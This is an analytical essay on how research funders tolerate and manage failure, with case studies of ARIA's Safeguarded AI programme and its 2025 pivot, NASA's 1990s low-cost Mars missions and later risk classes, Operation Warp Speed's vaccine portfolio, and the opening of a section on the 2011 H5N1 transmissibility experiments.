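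Britain's National Audit Office has urged UK Research and Innovation, a much larger public funder than ARIA, to take bolder decisions and accept well-managed risk, according to Government Transformation's *NAO urges UKRI to embrace risk and strengthen strategy*. The advice did not concern ARIA, but it suggests that auditors may judge a funder partly by how it manages failures.

ARIA sensibly does not try to spend everything it is allowed to. In 2025–26 it spent £152.3 million of an authorised £184 million. ARIA says it adjusts funding during the year as programmes grow, change or stop. A funder under pressure to use up its budget would have less reason to end a weak project.

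HHMI protects people for years and lets them decide what to drop, while ARIA's programme directors can end a team's project early. This difference matters for Manso's theory because, although the director keeps a job, a university team that loses its grant may feel much as it would after a failed NIH renewal. The HHMI study therefore gives only indirect support to ARIA's method.

### Safeguarded AI, from 2024 to 2026

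ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million, shows how the agency stops work in practice. The original plan came from the programme's first director, David Dalrymple. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he argued that ordinary tests of AI systems can reveal a danger but give little confidence that none exists, because testers can only try a finite number of inputs. He wanted a mathematical proof covering every plausible situation in which a system might operate.

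The proof would come from a process he called a "gatekeeper":

1. AI systems help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a precise definition of harm. People audit both.
2. Developers train an AI system to control the grid, and other AI systems search for a proof that the probability of harm stays below a chosen limit.
3. A simple, separately verified program checks the proof. If it passes, the controller can go into use.

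Nobody has to trust the AI system that found the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. Engineers set similar limits for automated aircraft. However, the guarantee applies to the real world only if the model includes everything that matters there.

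Dalrymple divided the programme into tools, machine learning and applications, and thought success in any one of them would make it worthwhile. The tools would let people write the models and check the proofs. The machine-learning work would adapt advanced AI systems to use these tools, and the applications would demonstrate the result in a real industry. His largest ambition was for scientists worldwide to agree that this was a practical route to safe AI, which might persuade rival developers to follow it together.

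ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work. It would first fund up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, and then choose one.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the award before choosing a recipient. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial development would soon produce many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to pay for. A success that someone else will soon achieve anyway adds very little, like the second success in the earlier arithmetic.

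The decision was informal. Dalrymple had mentioned to colleagues that ARIA would probably select none of the teams, and the chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple says it had not occurred to him that they could. Gur agreed at once. ARIA deserves credit for stopping quickly, and because it had committed the money in stages, the £18 million was still available for other work. But the outcome depended on somebody raising the question. A stopping rule could have made this automatic, for instance by requiring a review if commercial models reached a certain level before the award.

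ARIA then dropped the second phase of the applications work, which would have put AI systems with proven limits into industries such as energy and logistics. It let existing projects run to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to rapid progress, which had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use technology can serve both helpful and harmful purposes.) If powerful systems are openly available, showing companies a safer way to deploy AI does less to reduce the danger.

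By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann. In a new version of *Safeguarded AI*, she moves the £18 million into the tools and says the plan also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to help society withstand AI-related dangers, starting with cyberattacks. Its tools should let large numbers of AI agents produce software with mathematical proofs of its security, while people review the assumptions. ARIA expects the programme to end in late 2027. By September 2026 it was accepting proposals on a rolling basis from teams that would build such software, which a separate group would then try to break.

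According to ARIA, circumstances changed before anyone could find out whether the idea worked. Its stated reasons do not include a finding that the proofs were impossible or the gatekeeper unsafe. The machine-learning and applications work were both flawed in relying on assumptions about how quickly AI would advance and who would have access to it. The tools depended much less on those assumptions and are now the centre of the programme.

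This account calls for some caution because it comes from the people who designed and funded the programme, and "the world changed" is a more comfortable explanation than "our plan was wrong". Forecasting AI progress was part of the plan, so the mistaken forecast was one of the plan's failures. Dalrymple may also have expected ARIA to choose none of the teams because their proposals were weak, although he does not say so. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks several of the programme's smaller theory projects as closed without giving reasons, so a reader cannot tell which ones finished and which ones ARIA stopped.

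### Harm to people outside the project

In Manso's model, a failure harms only the employer, who gets less than they hoped for. The HHMI study has a similar limitation because it measures success by publications and citations, so a widely cited paper describing a dangerous technique would count as a success.

A rule that excuses failure can be too generous if it does not specify which kinds of failure it covers. If neither an accident nor an experiment that finds nothing affects a researcher's career, the researcher has no career reason to choose the safer of two promising experiments. A funder can excuse experiments that find nothing and still penalise carelessness, but it has to state in advance which failures it will excuse.

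The clause on failure in the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* does not draw this distinction or give a say to the people who might be harmed. Section 5 lets a government minister give ARIA binding directions when national security requires it, so someone outside the agency can stop a programme for that reason. For other kinds of harm, ARIA relies partly on its own approval process, which considers whether a programme's design is responsible.

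Dalrymple warned that if Safeguarded AI's machine-learning work succeeded, it would make AI easier to misuse as well as making accidents less likely. This is an example of sign uncertainty, or not knowing whether a project's overall effect will be good or bad. He wanted the work done in a secure environment, with a diverse board deciding what to publish or release. The board would have to ensure that the expected benefits to humanity substantially exceeded the risks, and at first the results "must not proliferate irreversibly".

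The board's test allows benefits to offset harm, but the ban on irreversible spread applies whatever the benefits, at least in the early stages. Dalrymple's plan included stricter safeguards against harm than a general tolerance of failure would require, but ARIA cancelled the part of the programme they were for.

The tools were always meant to be public, and they now receive most of the attention. ARIA plans to release them as open-source software, partly so that AI companies can use them to train models that are better at formal reasoning. Dalrymple thinks this would benefit everyone, since the models would get better at writing software that can be proved secure. The proof checker would also give companies a training signal that is hard to game. The same training might also make AI systems more capable in general, which could make the release a serious failure. Ammann treats how to reduce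 such side effects as a research question within the programme. ARIA can stop funding the tools at any time, but it cannot take back copies already downloaded.

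## NASA's low-cost missions of the 1990s

ARIA's chair says he could accept all but one of its early programmes missing their objectives, but the agency is too young to have had a run of public failures. NASA made a similar declaration in the 1990s and then had to act on it. In 1992 its administrator, Daniel Goldin, began the "Faster, Better, Cheaper" policy of flying many small robotic missions instead of a few expensive ones. He told managers, "It's OK to fail!" Nine of the first ten missions succeeded. In 1999 NASA lost four out of five missions, and many people came to see the policy as a mistake.

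### The record and its cost

A large spacecraft puts a lot of money at risk in one launch. According to McCurdy's history of the policy, *Faster, Better, Cheaper*, the budget for Mars Observer grew from $250 million to more than $800 million before launch. NASA lost the spacecraft in 1993. Tony Spear managed Mars Pathfinder, which landed a small rover in 1997, and in 1999 Goldin asked him to review how the policy was working. In *NASA FBC Task Final Report*, Spear recalls that Goldin wanted the agency to spread its risk across more missions.

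McCurdy counted 16 missions. Ward (2010), in *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited*, lists them as five to Mars, one to the Moon, two to comets and asteroids, three space telescopes, four Earth satellites and a test of an ion engine. The usual score is ten successes and six failures. However, one of the first ten missions failed and four failed in 1999, which makes only five failures in 15 missions. The sixth was almost certainly Clark, an Earth satellite that never flew. Breaking Defense reports that NASA cancelled Clark when its projected cost growth approached 23%, well above a limit of 15%. The stopping rule therefore worked as intended. Ten of the 15 missions NASA launched succeeded, a rate of 67% instead of 62.5%.

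Ward says that Pathfinder cost one fifteenth as much as Viking, NASA's Mars mission of 20 years earlier. At that price, even if nine out of ten Pathfinders failed, each successful landing would cost less than a Viking that was certain to work. All 16 missions together cost less than Cassini, a large mission to Saturn, so each success cost on average under a tenth of Cassini's price, including the cost of the failures.

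The Mars missions allow a closer comparison. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) gives their approximate development costs in 1999 dollars:

| Project | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | $250 million | Success |
| Mars Pathfinder | $200 million | Success |
| Mars '98 (Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander) | $190 million | Both lost |

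The three projects cost about $640 million and produced two successes, or about $320 million per success. Mars Observer cost more than twice that and failed. The comparison is rough, partly because the Mars Observer figures may cover different expenses.

Counting successes also treats a small mission as equal to a large one. *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects* (Dillon and Madsen, 2015) takes some account of size by comparing scientific publications per dollar. Across all of NASA's uncrewed missions launched between 1974 and 2007, the low-cost ones produced more publications per dollar than other types. Publications vary in importance, but this is still a fairer comparison than counting spacecraft.

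Ward argues that success per dollar is what matters, because NASA is limited by money rather than by the number of attempts. He would accept 10,000 failures if they came with ten successes for the total price of one. He admits that this offer would be unattractive if the missions carried people. The argument works for robotic spacecraft because a crash on Mars harms no one.

### How NASA lost three missions at Mars

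Mars Climate Orbiter was supposed to study the planet's weather and relay signals from Mars Polar Lander. Sunlight pushed unevenly on its single solar panel, and flywheels inside the spacecraft absorbed the turning force. Thrusters had to fire to slow the flywheels 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and each firing slightly changed the spacecraft's course.

NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss of the spacecraft to the software that reported its thruster firings. The software used pound-seconds instead of the metric units (newton-seconds) that the specification required. The navigators therefore underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45, and the error grew over a journey of more than nine months.

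The navigators planned for the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars on its first approach. In the final week they lowered their estimate to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival they lowered it again, to as little as 110 km. The orbiter could survive an altitude as low as 80 km. Calculations after the loss put its actual altitude at 57 km.

During the spring and summer, staff noticed that different ways of calculating the course disagreed, but they reported this only informally and nobody resolved it. They also had the option of a final course correction but had not prepared adequately for it. Engineers found the error within a week of losing the spacecraft. In a NASA (2009) safety message, Tom Gavin of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, said that people will always make errors, so the problem was the failure to find this one.

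Ten weeks later, NASA lost Mars Polar Lander. When the lander extended its legs during descent, the movement probably triggered sensors designed to detect the ground. The software registered this as a landing and shut down the engines. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* puts the shutdown at about 40 metres above the surface and the impact at about 80 km per hour.

A test of the whole lander could have revealed this, but engineers had wired the sensors incorrectly and did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring. After the orbiter was lost, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that could go wrong with the landing. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the experts listed this exact failure, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing satisfied them.

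The cause is only probable because the lander could not send data during its descent. NASA's independent team called this a major mistake, since engineers designing the next lander could learn little from the loss. A failed mission can be a useful experiment only if its budget covers instruments to record what happened.

Two small probes called Deep Space 2 travelled with the lander and were also lost. They were meant to test ten new technologies by hitting the Martian surface at about 200 metres per second. The original plan included a high-speed impact test of a complete probe on Earth, but managers at JPL and NASA dropped it to save money and time, after assessing and approving the risk. JPL's investigators could not find a probable cause for the loss, and NASA learned little about whether the technologies worked.

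### Failures of novelty and failures of checking

Spear considered NASA's failure rate too high and attributed most of the decade's failures to poor communication and to mistakes in engineering and management, not to ambition. By his account, Goldin had meant to encourage managers to attempt difficult missions with large potential rewards. Failure on such a mission could be honourable, but failure through mistakes was "not tolerable".

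NASA's independent team made a similar distinction. It accepted the risk of using new technology or pursuing valuable science, but rejected the risk of skipping independent reviews and realistic tests. The orbiter's failure clearly falls in the second category, because converting pounds to newtons is not experimental. Deep Space 1, an earlier mission, succeeded even though it tested an ion engine and software that let the spacecraft operate on its own. When the project ran short of time and resources, NASA reduced the mission's requirements and delayed the launch by several months.

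Deep Space 2 is harder to classify. Its loss resembles the failures Goldin had permitted, because the technologies were new and the managers had knowingly accepted the risk. But the risk they accepted was that of not testing the probes properly. Formal approval made that decision clearer but did not make it a good one, and the independent team concluded that the probes were not ready to launch.

Checking also costs money, so a programme that cuts budgets will tend to do less of it. The independent team found that Mars '98 was underfunded by at least 30%. Its budget, launch date and scientific goals were fixed, and the rocket could be changed very little, so the project could only cut its safety margin. NASA headquarters thought JPL had agreed that the plan was feasible, while JPL's managers thought headquarters would not allow any increase in cost. JPL had also gone from running between one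 and four flight projects at a time to running between 10 and 15, and it had too few experienced managers for them.

Extra checking that adds 30% to the cost of each mission lowers the cost per success only if it raises the success rate from 62.5% to more than 81%. For Mars '98, though, some of the missing checks would have cost little compared with a lost spacecraft. Engineers needed only to repeat a test with the correct wiring, or to find out why two calculations disagreed.

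### Whether 1999 was bad luck

Suppose every mission had the same 62.5% chance of success, independently of the others. The probability of losing at least four out of a given five would be

5 × 0.375⁴ × 0.625 + 0.375⁵ ≈ 6.9%.

This makes luck look like a worse explanation than it is, because people picked out the five missions of 1999 after seeing that they were the worst run in the series. The series of 16 missions contains 12 runs of five consecutive missions, and the probability that at least one of those runs includes four or more losses is about 35%.

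Clark complicates the calculation because NASA cancelled it before launch. If we leave it out and distribute the five remaining failures at random among 15 missions, the chance of such a run is about 13%. That is low enough to be suspicious, but it doesn't rule out luck.

These figures are also valid only if the missions were independent, and the Mars missions were not. The orbiter and lander belonged to the same underfunded project, and the Deep Space 2 probes rode to Mars on the lander's carrier. Missions that share a project or a spacecraft are more likely to fail together.

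Ward thinks the cluster of failures supports the policy, because a basic flaw in the method should have produced failures evenly throughout the decade. This argument is weak, since failures often cluster by chance even when the failure rate is constant. The investigations are better evidence. Spear found that the first missions fitted their budgets fairly well, and that NASA then demanded too much of some of the second generation. The method worked at first, but stopped working as NASA kept cutting costs and adding goals.

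### Too much risk, or an overreaction

The board that investigated the orbiter wrote in its second report, NASA (2000), that NASA's focus on cost and schedule had pushed risk beyond acceptable levels on some projects. It wanted the agency to adopt a new principle, "Mission Success First".

Dillon and Madsen, by contrast, argue that the stigma of a few highly visible losses has discouraged NASA from learning from a policy that was good value. They recommend that NASA again set itself ambitious goals for science, but not for human exploration.

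Both views can be right, because the low-cost missions could have been good value on average even if the cuts had gone too far by the end. Dillon and Madsen's result describes the average return, while the investigators were judging some of the last missions, on which the cuts went deepest. The sensible response would have been to restore some money and checking to each mission while still flying many of them.

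The reviewers broadly supported keeping the low-cost approach. Spear reported that none of the hundreds of people he interviewed wanted to return to the old one. JPL's investigators warned against rejecting the low-cost methods out of hand. Spaceflight Now reported that a NASA team that evaluated the policy after the losses considered its principles valid "if properly applied" and expected occasional failures to continue. In practice, the agency became more cautious. According to a strategy+business summary of a study of 31 low-cost projects from 1992 to 2008, NASA applied its successful methods inconsistently and returned to big-budget thinking after a series of failures.

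Goldin's statement was easy to abandon partly because it did not specify how many losses were acceptable or which kinds of failure it covered. The independent team found that managers had different ideas of what counted as prudent risk. Nextgov's *Fine-tune 'faster, better, cheaper'* (2001) reports a warning from NASA's inspector general that the lack of written guidance could weaken accountability.

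Spear proposed a success rate above 80%, but only after the losses. If Goldin had announced that target in 1992, the final record of 10 successes in 16 missions would have fallen short, but a programme with a true success rate of exactly 80% would have at least six failures in 16 missions about 8% of the time. NASA would still have had to decide whether to change course, but it could have compared the results with a standard it chose before the losses. Publicity made such a comparison harder. The orbiter board noted that NASA's growing efforts to involve the public had made its failures as well as its successes more visible.

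### Mission risk classes

NASA now states its tolerance for each mission in writing. Its directive on risk classification, which goes back at least to June 2004 according to NASA's *NPR 8705.4A*, sorts robotic missions and instruments into four classes. The current version, NASA (2024), offers these guidelines:

| Class | Risk tolerance | Priority | Main mission lasts | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
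| A | Lowest | Very high | More than 5 years | Very high |
| B | Low | High | 3 to 5 years | High |
| C | Moderate | Medium | 1 to 3 years | Medium |
| D | High | Low | Less than 1 year | Medium to low |

Cost also matters, and no single factor determines the class. A two-month mission could be Class A if it were important enough. The head of the NASA directorate responsible for the mission chooses the class, with support from the agency's chief engineer and its chief of safety and mission assurance. The directorate head must record the reasons by an early decision point, and can change the class only while the project is in its planning phase. A directorate can also give a mission more freedom than Class D allows.

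The class determines how much protection the mission itself gets. For Class D, engineers must guard only against faults that could injure people or cause collateral damage. For Class A, they must also guard against faults that would prevent the mission from meeting its objectives. Rules on launch-range safety, nuclear material, orbital debris and the contamination of other planets are the same for every class. NASA can therefore accept a high chance of losing a cheap spacecraft without accepting a higher chance of hurting a bystander.

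The tolerances are still imprecise because the directive describes the classes in words, without giving acceptable probabilities of loss. According to a NASA (2023) presentation, the agency accepts large cost overruns on Class A missions to push technical risk as close to zero as possible, while Class D missions have little room for overruns. The presentation also describes the differences between classes as more psychological and cultural than quantitative.

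NASA has nonetheless continued to encourage Class D missions. Edwards (2018) reports in *NASA Issues New Policy to Advance High-Risk Space Missions* that the agency simplified its management rules for those costing less than $150 million. One Class D mission, TROPICS, lost its first two small satellites when their rocket failed (New Space Economy, *The Good, The Bad, and The Ugly… “Class D” Payload Explained*, 2022). Officials could defend that loss by pointing to the risk tolerance they had recorded beforehand. But the classes apply to one mission at a time, and the directive does not set how many Class D losses should lead NASA to change course, so after another year like 1999, officials would again have to choose that number under pressure.

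## Operation Warp Speed and the effect of urgency

Operation Warp Speed, announced on 15 May 2020, was a partnership on Covid-19 vaccines between the US health and defence departments and private companies. It paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, accepting that some of those factories and doses would be useless. The government spent this extra money to save time and kept most of the tests, whereas NASA's low-cost missions saved money partly by leaving tests out.

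Vaccines have traditionally taken more than ten years to develop, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. BioCentury reports that sceptics of the programme pointed out that nobody had ever taken a vaccine against a new pathogen from discovery to approval in under four. Most candidates also fail along the way. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, describe a model they built to advise governments. Their assumptions of August 2020 imply a chance of success of no more than 29% for a vaccine already in final trials, and about 8% at best for one still in animal tests. (They count a vaccine as a success only if its maker can also produce it quickly on a large scale.)

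Waiting for better evidence was harmful too. By January 2021 the pandemic was killing about 300,000 people and reducing world output by about $500 billion each month.

### Two vaccines on each of four platforms

The programme's chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, published its strategy with a colleague in August 2020. Slaoui and Hepburn (2020), in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines*, planned a portfolio of eight vaccines, two on each of four platforms. A platform is a general method of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new virus. The four were:

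- mRNA, which gives human cells genetic instructions for making one protein from the virus;
- a disabled virus that carries such instructions into cells but cannot multiply;
- the protein itself, mixed with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response;
- a weakened, engineered virus that can still multiply.

Each vaccine had to be able to enter large trials between July and November 2020, and its maker had to show it could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The goal was to have as many as 300 million doses available by then.

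Choosing two vaccines per platform protects against two kinds of failure. Suppose each platform has an 80% chance of being sound, and each vaccine on a sound platform has a 50% chance of working. These are two of the values Ahuja and colleagues used for vaccines in final trials.

| Portfolio | Chance that at least one vaccine works |
|---|---|
| Eight vaccines on one platform | 80% |
| Four vaccines, each on a different platform | 87% |
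| Eight vaccines, two on each of four platforms | 97% |

The second vaccine on each platform protects against the failure of a single candidate, and the other platforms protect against a flaw shared by all vaccines made with the same method. Neither helps if something about the virus makes every vaccine fail. Ahuja and colleagues put that risk at 10%, which would lower each figure in the table by a tenth.

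The programme eventually announced six vaccines on three platforms and never used the fourth. In this example, that reduces the chance of a success from 97% to 94%.

### How the programme saved time

Companies normally test a vaccine in animals, then in three increasingly large phases of human trials, and expand production once they expect approval. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites two companies that say they work in sequence partly to limit their losses, because the later phases cost the most and each phase helps them decide whether to pay for the next.

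Some of the time saved in 2020 was not due to Operation Warp Speed. Scientists at Moderna and the NIH settled on their vaccine's design on 13 January, two days after the Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received the vaccine 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Operation Warp Speed began two months after that.

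Companies also saved time on animal studies. GAO found that at least half of the six companies began human trials before finishing some of these studies. They relied on results from other vaccines on the same platform or ran the animal studies alongside the human trials. One company already had more than ten animal safety studies of its platform.

The companies then overlapped the phases of their human trials. All of them first collected early safety and antibody data from a small group, but every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing phase 1. One company reviewed its data in three weeks before moving to phase 3, a review that might normally take six months.

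Meanwhile, manufacturers prepared to produce vaccines that might never win approval. The government helped pay for buildings, equipment, staff training, vials and syringes. If a factory takes six months to build and a trial has four months left, building during the trial delivers the vaccine in six months instead of ten. CEPI (2022), an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, lists manufacturing at risk and combined trial phases among the steps that accelerated vaccine development.

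Companies had too little reason to build all this capacity themselves. Ahuja and colleagues estimate that raising the supply available in January 2021 from two billion to three billion courses a year was worth $1.75 trillion to society but only about $30 billion to manufacturers in extra revenue.

A government can close that gap by promising to buy a vaccine if it succeeds, or by paying for the factory whether or not the vaccine works. Suppose a factory costs $100 million. A company with a 20% chance of success needs a promise of $500 million to break even, while one with a 50% chance needs only $200 million. If the government cannot tell them apart and promises each $500 million, it should expect to pay $350 million. Paying for both factories directly would cost $200 million. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend relying mainly on direct payments, but covering slightly less than the full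 cost so that companies with no realistic chance stay away.

According to GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021), the US government ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, but paid nothing until the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. It paid the other five companies as they reached agreed milestones, whether or not their vaccines were authorised. Moderna could also earn an extra $3 a dose if its vaccine was authorised by the end of January 2021. The government could end these contracts early, usually by paying for the work already done, so it kept some of the benefits of committing money in stages.

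### Which risks rose

Slaoui compared the search for a vaccine to driving a racing car. In *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, he told Simunaci that his team had worked out which parts of the process it could speed up and which it shouldn't.

Most of the added risk was financial. A failed vaccine would leave unusable doses and factories equipped for the wrong product. GAO reports that one company also skipped the search for the lowest effective dose and accepted that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary.

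Despite the urgency, Slaoui and Hepburn planned phase 3 trials with 30,000 to 50,000 participants each, when such trials usually involve several hundred to several thousand. A larger trial records more side effects and produces a result sooner because infections accumulate faster.

The test of success was also strict. *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022) explains that a monitoring board compared infections in the vaccinated and placebo groups at points fixed in advance. This made it harder to stop a trial when the results happened to look good. The FDA said a vaccine should be at least 50% effective and kept the final decision.

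The first two authorisations relied on a median of about two months of safety monitoring after the second dose, while a full licence application typically includes at least six. The FDA defended the shorter period by arguing that most side effects appear within a month and a half. Because the trials overlapped, thousands of volunteers also received a vaccine before the earlier studies were complete. The programme protected the public fairly well, but it transferred some extra risk to volunteers as well as to taxpayers.

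Even very large trials can miss rare harms. Early reports showed about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine. At that rate, a trial that gives 40,000 doses would produce fewer than one on average. Monitoring after authorisation has to find such reactions, and the authorities must be willing to act on them. In April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing the Janssen vaccine after six reports of a rare and severe type of blood clot.

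### What became of the six vaccines

The table combines federal funding as of late 2020, from *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials*, with each vaccine's progress by 27 March 2021, from GAO.

| Vaccine | Platform | Federal funding | Progress in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorised 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.48 billion | Authorised 18 December 2020 |
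| Janssen | Disabled virus | $1.46 billion | Authorised 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Disabled virus | $1.2 billion | Phase 3 results announced, no application |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.67 billion | In phase 3 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $2.1 billion | In phase 2 |

The FDA authorised Novavax's vaccine in July 2022, but never authorised AstraZeneca's or Sanofi's.

The first two vaccines to succeed, each about 95% effective in trials, used mRNA, which no licensed vaccine had used before. The protein platform, already used in hepatitis B vaccines, was the slowest, so a government that had backed only the most proven method would have waited much longer.

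The three vaccines that had not been authorised by the end of March accounted for about $5 billion of the $10.9 billion in the table. Not all of that was wasted, since Novavax's vaccine eventually reached Americans and other countries used AstraZeneca's. Losing the full $5 billion would have equalled about seven hours of the pandemic's cost to the world economy.

GAO concluded that the companies had generally followed traditional development practices, with some adaptations. It also found that the programme had not met its production goal.

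### The case for a larger portfolio

Ahuja and colleagues argue that governments should have backed more vaccines and built more capacity for each. In their model, a vaccine has to clear four hurdles:

1. A vaccine against the virus must be possible at all (90%).
2. The platform must work. They put this at 80% for established platforms, 60% for mRNA and 40% for DNA, a more experimental method.
3. The vaccine's particular version of the platform must work (80%).
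4. The vaccine itself must work. This chance rises from 14% during animal tests to 50% in phase 3.

Vaccines on the same platform share the first two hurdles and sometimes the third, so they tend to fail together. The economists then looked for the portfolio with the greatest net benefit. They assumed that capacity to make one course a year cost $10, and that building it early would make vaccines available three months sooner.

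The best US portfolio contained 27 vaccines, with enough capacity to make 462 million courses a month. That is more than the country's population, but only about 98 million of those courses were expected to come from vaccines that worked. The plan would cost $170 per person and bring benefits worth $923.

Returns diminished quickly, as in the earlier arithmetic. Spending half as much, on 18 vaccines, would have achieved 84% of the benefit. The other half was still worth spending, because it added about $148 of benefit per person for $85.

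Greater urgency justified backing more vaccines. If building capacity early saved six months instead of three, the best number of vaccines for the US to back rose to 30. If capacity cost four times as much, that number fell to 12.

They also compared their recommendations with what governments did:

| | Early capacity in vaccines later approved | Vaccination complete | Benefit over no early building |
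|---|---|---|---|
| US, recommended | 1.05 billion courses | March 2021 | $557 billion |
| US, actual | 0.45 billion courses | July 2021 | $390 billion |
| World, recommended | 7.12 billion courses | October 2021 | $2.7 trillion |
| World, actual | 3.75 billion courses | June 2022 | $1.6 trillion |

By this estimate, the benefits of the early US investment far exceeded its cost, and a larger investment would have been worth another $167 billion. Alex Tabarrok, one of the economists, recalls in Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that they recommended that high-income countries invest $100 billion or more and met "sticker shock" everywhere.

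The assumed success rates turned out to be too pessimistic. The August assumptions implied only about an 11% chance that both mRNA vaccines would succeed, but by January 2021 only one vaccine that had received substantial investment had definitely failed. The argument for many vaccines doesn't depend much on these rates, however. When the economists made each vaccine half as likely to fail at the final stage, the best number for the US fell only from 27 to 25, although the capacity it needed fell by 27%. They also erred in the opposite direction by expecting treatments and other measures to remove half of the harm before vaccines arrived.

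The completion dates are more doubtful. They assume that factories could expand as planned and that health services could deliver doses as fast as they arrived, and they come from economists who were assessing their own advice. But the benefits of acting earlier were so large that the case for building early would hold even if the dates were substantially wrong.

The model also assumes that a failed vaccine costs only the money spent on it, so it has no term for harm. The first version of the earlier portfolio formula also lacked one.

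### Why the failures stayed mostly harmless

Researchers can easily measure whether a vaccine achieves its main purpose. They can count infections in two groups and compare the results with a standard the regulator set beforehand. Slaoui and Hepburn also arranged for the companies to use the same measures of success, so that officials could compare the vaccines.

When a vaccine failed, the authorities could keep it from the public. The Australian government risked a lot of public money by ordering 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine. The developers abandoned the vaccine after it caused some standard HIV tests to give false positive results in trials, and the general population never received it. Building a factory early is also safe for the public, because stored doses cannot injure anyone.

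Officials could also estimate the value of speed. The loss from a month's delay was uncertain but clearly far larger than the cost of a few unnecessary factories. Without such an estimate, an organisation can use urgency to justify almost any risk.

An authorised vaccine can still injure people, sometimes irreversibly. The FDA can accept these injuries because the legal test is whether a vaccine's known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. This is easier to defend than most trade-offs between lives because the people who accept the injection usually receive much of the protection themselves, unlike bystanders harmed by someone else's experiment.

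Dartmouth's *Accelerating Innovation Based on Pandemic Lessons* describes a paper on where governments could use the Operation Warp Speed approach again. The paper recommends it for urgent national priorities with a clearly defined technological goal, and suggests carbon capture and a drug or vaccine for Alzheimer's disease. The conditions should also include a reliable way to withhold a product that fails. More money can speed up AI safety grants, for instance, but no regulator checks the results of each grant before they can affect the public.

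### Shortages and distrust

Slaoui predicted in May 2020 that the programme would deliver a few hundred million doses by the end of the year. BioCentury calls this too optimistic by an order of magnitude. By 31 January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what Pfizer and Moderna had agreed to supply by the end of March. Manufacturers lacked trained staff and vial-filling facilities, and one manufacturer waited up to 12 weeks for supplies that used to take one week.

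Starting later would have left even fewer doses, so the shortages do not show that building early was a mistake. But the portfolio did have a weakness. Officials had chosen different companies and platforms to avoid a shared flaw, yet two of the six vaccines, Janssen's and AstraZeneca's, depended on the same Baltimore factory for the US market's bulk vaccine. In early 2021, material from AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated a batch of Janssen's at the factory, which was run by the contractor Emergent BioSolutions.

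Critics also objected that rich countries were buying up the supply. If the world can make only a fixed number of doses, every early order by a rich country delays vaccination in poorer ones. Ahuja and colleagues reply that early orders also pay for new factories, which can later supply everyone. They note that capacity at the end of 2020 exceeded the first forecasts. This is a reasonable defence of building more capacity, but it doesn't help people who died waiting for a vaccine.

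Public trust has been a longer-lasting problem. In September 2025 President Trump, whose first administration created the programme, publicly asked drug companies for data showing that the vaccines were safe and effective. The National Academy of Medicine's *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed* (2025) welcomed the call for transparency and set out evidence that the vaccines worked. Trump's request doesn't prove that rapid development caused the distrust, since people had many other reasons to argue about vaccines. Officials may have added to it by oversimplifying the process. Simunaci's article for the defence department begins by assuring readers that fast does not mean dangerous. That was broadly true, but readers who later learned of the unfinished animal studies and the two months of follow-up could reasonably feel that officials had left something out.

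## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to prepare for them

When a vaccine failed in Operation Warp Speed, officials could leave the doses in a warehouse. Some research on infectious diseases lacks this safeguard, because scientists create dangerous viruses to learn how a natural one could start a pandemic. They hope the findings will help health authorities watch for warning signs and prepare vaccines. But if a laboratory virus escapes, it may cause the disaster the research was supposed to prevent. Virologists and their critics have argued about this work since 2011, and their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of about 40 million.

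### The bird flu experiments and the 2014 pause

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people. It has killed nearly 60% of those known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily between people. By late 2011, two teams had made versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. Both teams received NIH funding, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

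The US government's biosecurity advisory board examined the work only after the teams had made the viruses and tried to publish their results. The board first wanted the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012.

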